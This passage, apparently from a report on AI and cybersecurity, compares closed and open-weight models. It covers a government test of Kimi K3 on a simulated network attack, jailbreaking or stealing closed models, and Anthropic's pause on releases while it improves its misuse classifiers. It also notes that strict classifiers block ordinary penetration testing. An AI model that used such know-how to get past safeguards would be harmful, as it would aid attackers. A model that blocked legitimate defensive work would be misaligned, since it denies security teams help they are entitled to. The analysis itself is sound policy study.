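The lag varies by task. In the joint test by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network on average, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 was also significantly worse at developing exploits. However, TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model completed the whole attack in one of its attempts, and that the agencies considered it capable of attacking small, weakly defended companies if someone directed it and gave it initial access to the network. The simulation had no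 defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

An open model may already be good enough for a small criminal group attacking small companies. A group that wants to break into a well-defended bank still has a reason to try to jailbreak or steal the best closed model. The hardware needed to run a large open model is a limited barrier, because attackers can rent it by the hour. A model with 3 trillion parameters, like Kimi K3.1 Pro, takes up about 3 terabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, which requires dozens of data-centre GPUs.

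These measurements all concern cyberattacks and can't be carried over to biology, where developers can filter the training data with less harm to useful skills and an attacker also needs a laboratory. If data filtering remains effective in large models, open models could lag behind closed ones for much longer in biology.

### The case that openness helps defenders

A comparison of closed and open models should consider defenders as well as attackers. Moonshot argues that open-weight models let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention. A hospital or small utility company can run such a model on its own machines without sending its code to anyone.

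Strict safeguards make this argument stronger. Anthropic intended Fable 5's classifiers to block penetration testing and exploit development, which are ordinary work for a security team. For a defender outside the vetted programmes, an open model may be the best one available. Researchers also depend on open models. Most of what people outside the big companies know about adversarial suffixes and circuit breakers comes from experiments on models whose parameters they could examine.

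Open models can help defenders find flaws, but defenders still have to fix them. An attacker needs one flaw in one old system, while the system's owner has to find the flaw, write a fix and install it, often without the staff to do so. A free model doesn't give a neglected system someone to maintain it. Open models probably help well-run organisations more than they help attackers, but probably help attackers more than they help organisations that neglect their systems.

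Governments may limit which models developers can release openly. ChinaTechNews reports that in October 2026, China proposed banning the export of AI technology for generating malware and restricting the export of tools that use AI to discover vulnerabilities. The draft was still open for comment. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, so a strict version could widen the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity.

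### Anthropic's pause on new releases

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in an essay on 30 November 2026 that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He explained that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause delayed some launches, and Amodei gave no end date for it in that passage. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

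The essay announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next generation of models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic wants to use that time to improve alignment and make its weights harder to steal. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei described the delay as proactive and said no incident had prompted it.

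The release pause is strong evidence about how long the advantage will last, because the company that paused had safeguards that had just done as well as any on FAR.AI's leaderboard. Classifiers that are good enough for one model may not be good enough for the next, since a more capable model can do more damage each time a classifier fails. Providers therefore have to improve their safeguards at least as fast as their models, or hold the models back.

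Withholding a model is the one safeguard that open developers can use as well as closed ones, but they lose it once they publish the weights. Moonshot had to decide whether its precautions were sufficient before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Anthropic can release a model to a few vetted customers, widen access in stages, and restrict it again if a serious jailbreak appears.

A pause also affects the race with open models, but the direction isn't obvious. Open developers can use the time to catch up, so the new classifiers would protect a smaller lead once the model is released. But some of them train on closed models' answers, which they can't do with a model that nobody outside Anthropic can use.
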